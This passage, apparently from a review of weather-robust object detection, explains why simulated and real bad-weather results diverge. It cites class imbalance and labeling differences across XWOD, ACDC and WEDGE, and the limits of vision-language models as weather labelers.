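Simulated and real results can disagree even when the simulation is accurate, because real bad-weather photographs differ from clear ones in more than the weather. In XWOD, cars make up 85% of the boxes in snow images but only 38% in flood images, where people and bicycles are common. A difference in score between the two therefore reflects the objects as well as the weather. Many of XWOD's tornado images may also show traffic in fairly clear air with a tornado in the distance, which would explain why the detector did so well on them.

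ACDC reduces this problem by including clear-weather photographs of the same places. An evaluator can compare a detector's score on a foggy street with its score on the same street on a clear day, although the cars and people will have changed. Mahin and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested on ACDC's foggy images.

Labeling rules also differ between collections. XWOD's annotators skipped heavily obscured silhouettes, while WEDGE's boxed distant vehicles visible only as blurred headlights. A detector that ignores faint objects would lose recall on WEDGE but not on XWOD, even in equally thick fog.

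Weather can be hard to label. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of vision-language models to judge whether images showed a given kind of weather. The jury accepted only 92% of real snow photographs and 93% of real rain photographs, probably because light snow can be invisible and a road can dry quickly. It accepted the best artificial images at least as often.

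Chen and colleagues had four commercial models sort 700 XWOD images into the seven weather types. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the dataset's label on 76% of them. Some of the mismatches are surely the model's mistakes, but XWOD allows only one label per image, and a photograph can show both heavy rain and a flooded street. Scores for "rain" and "flooding" therefore depend partly on which label someone chose. A simulator avoids this problem because it records the exact setting of every effect.
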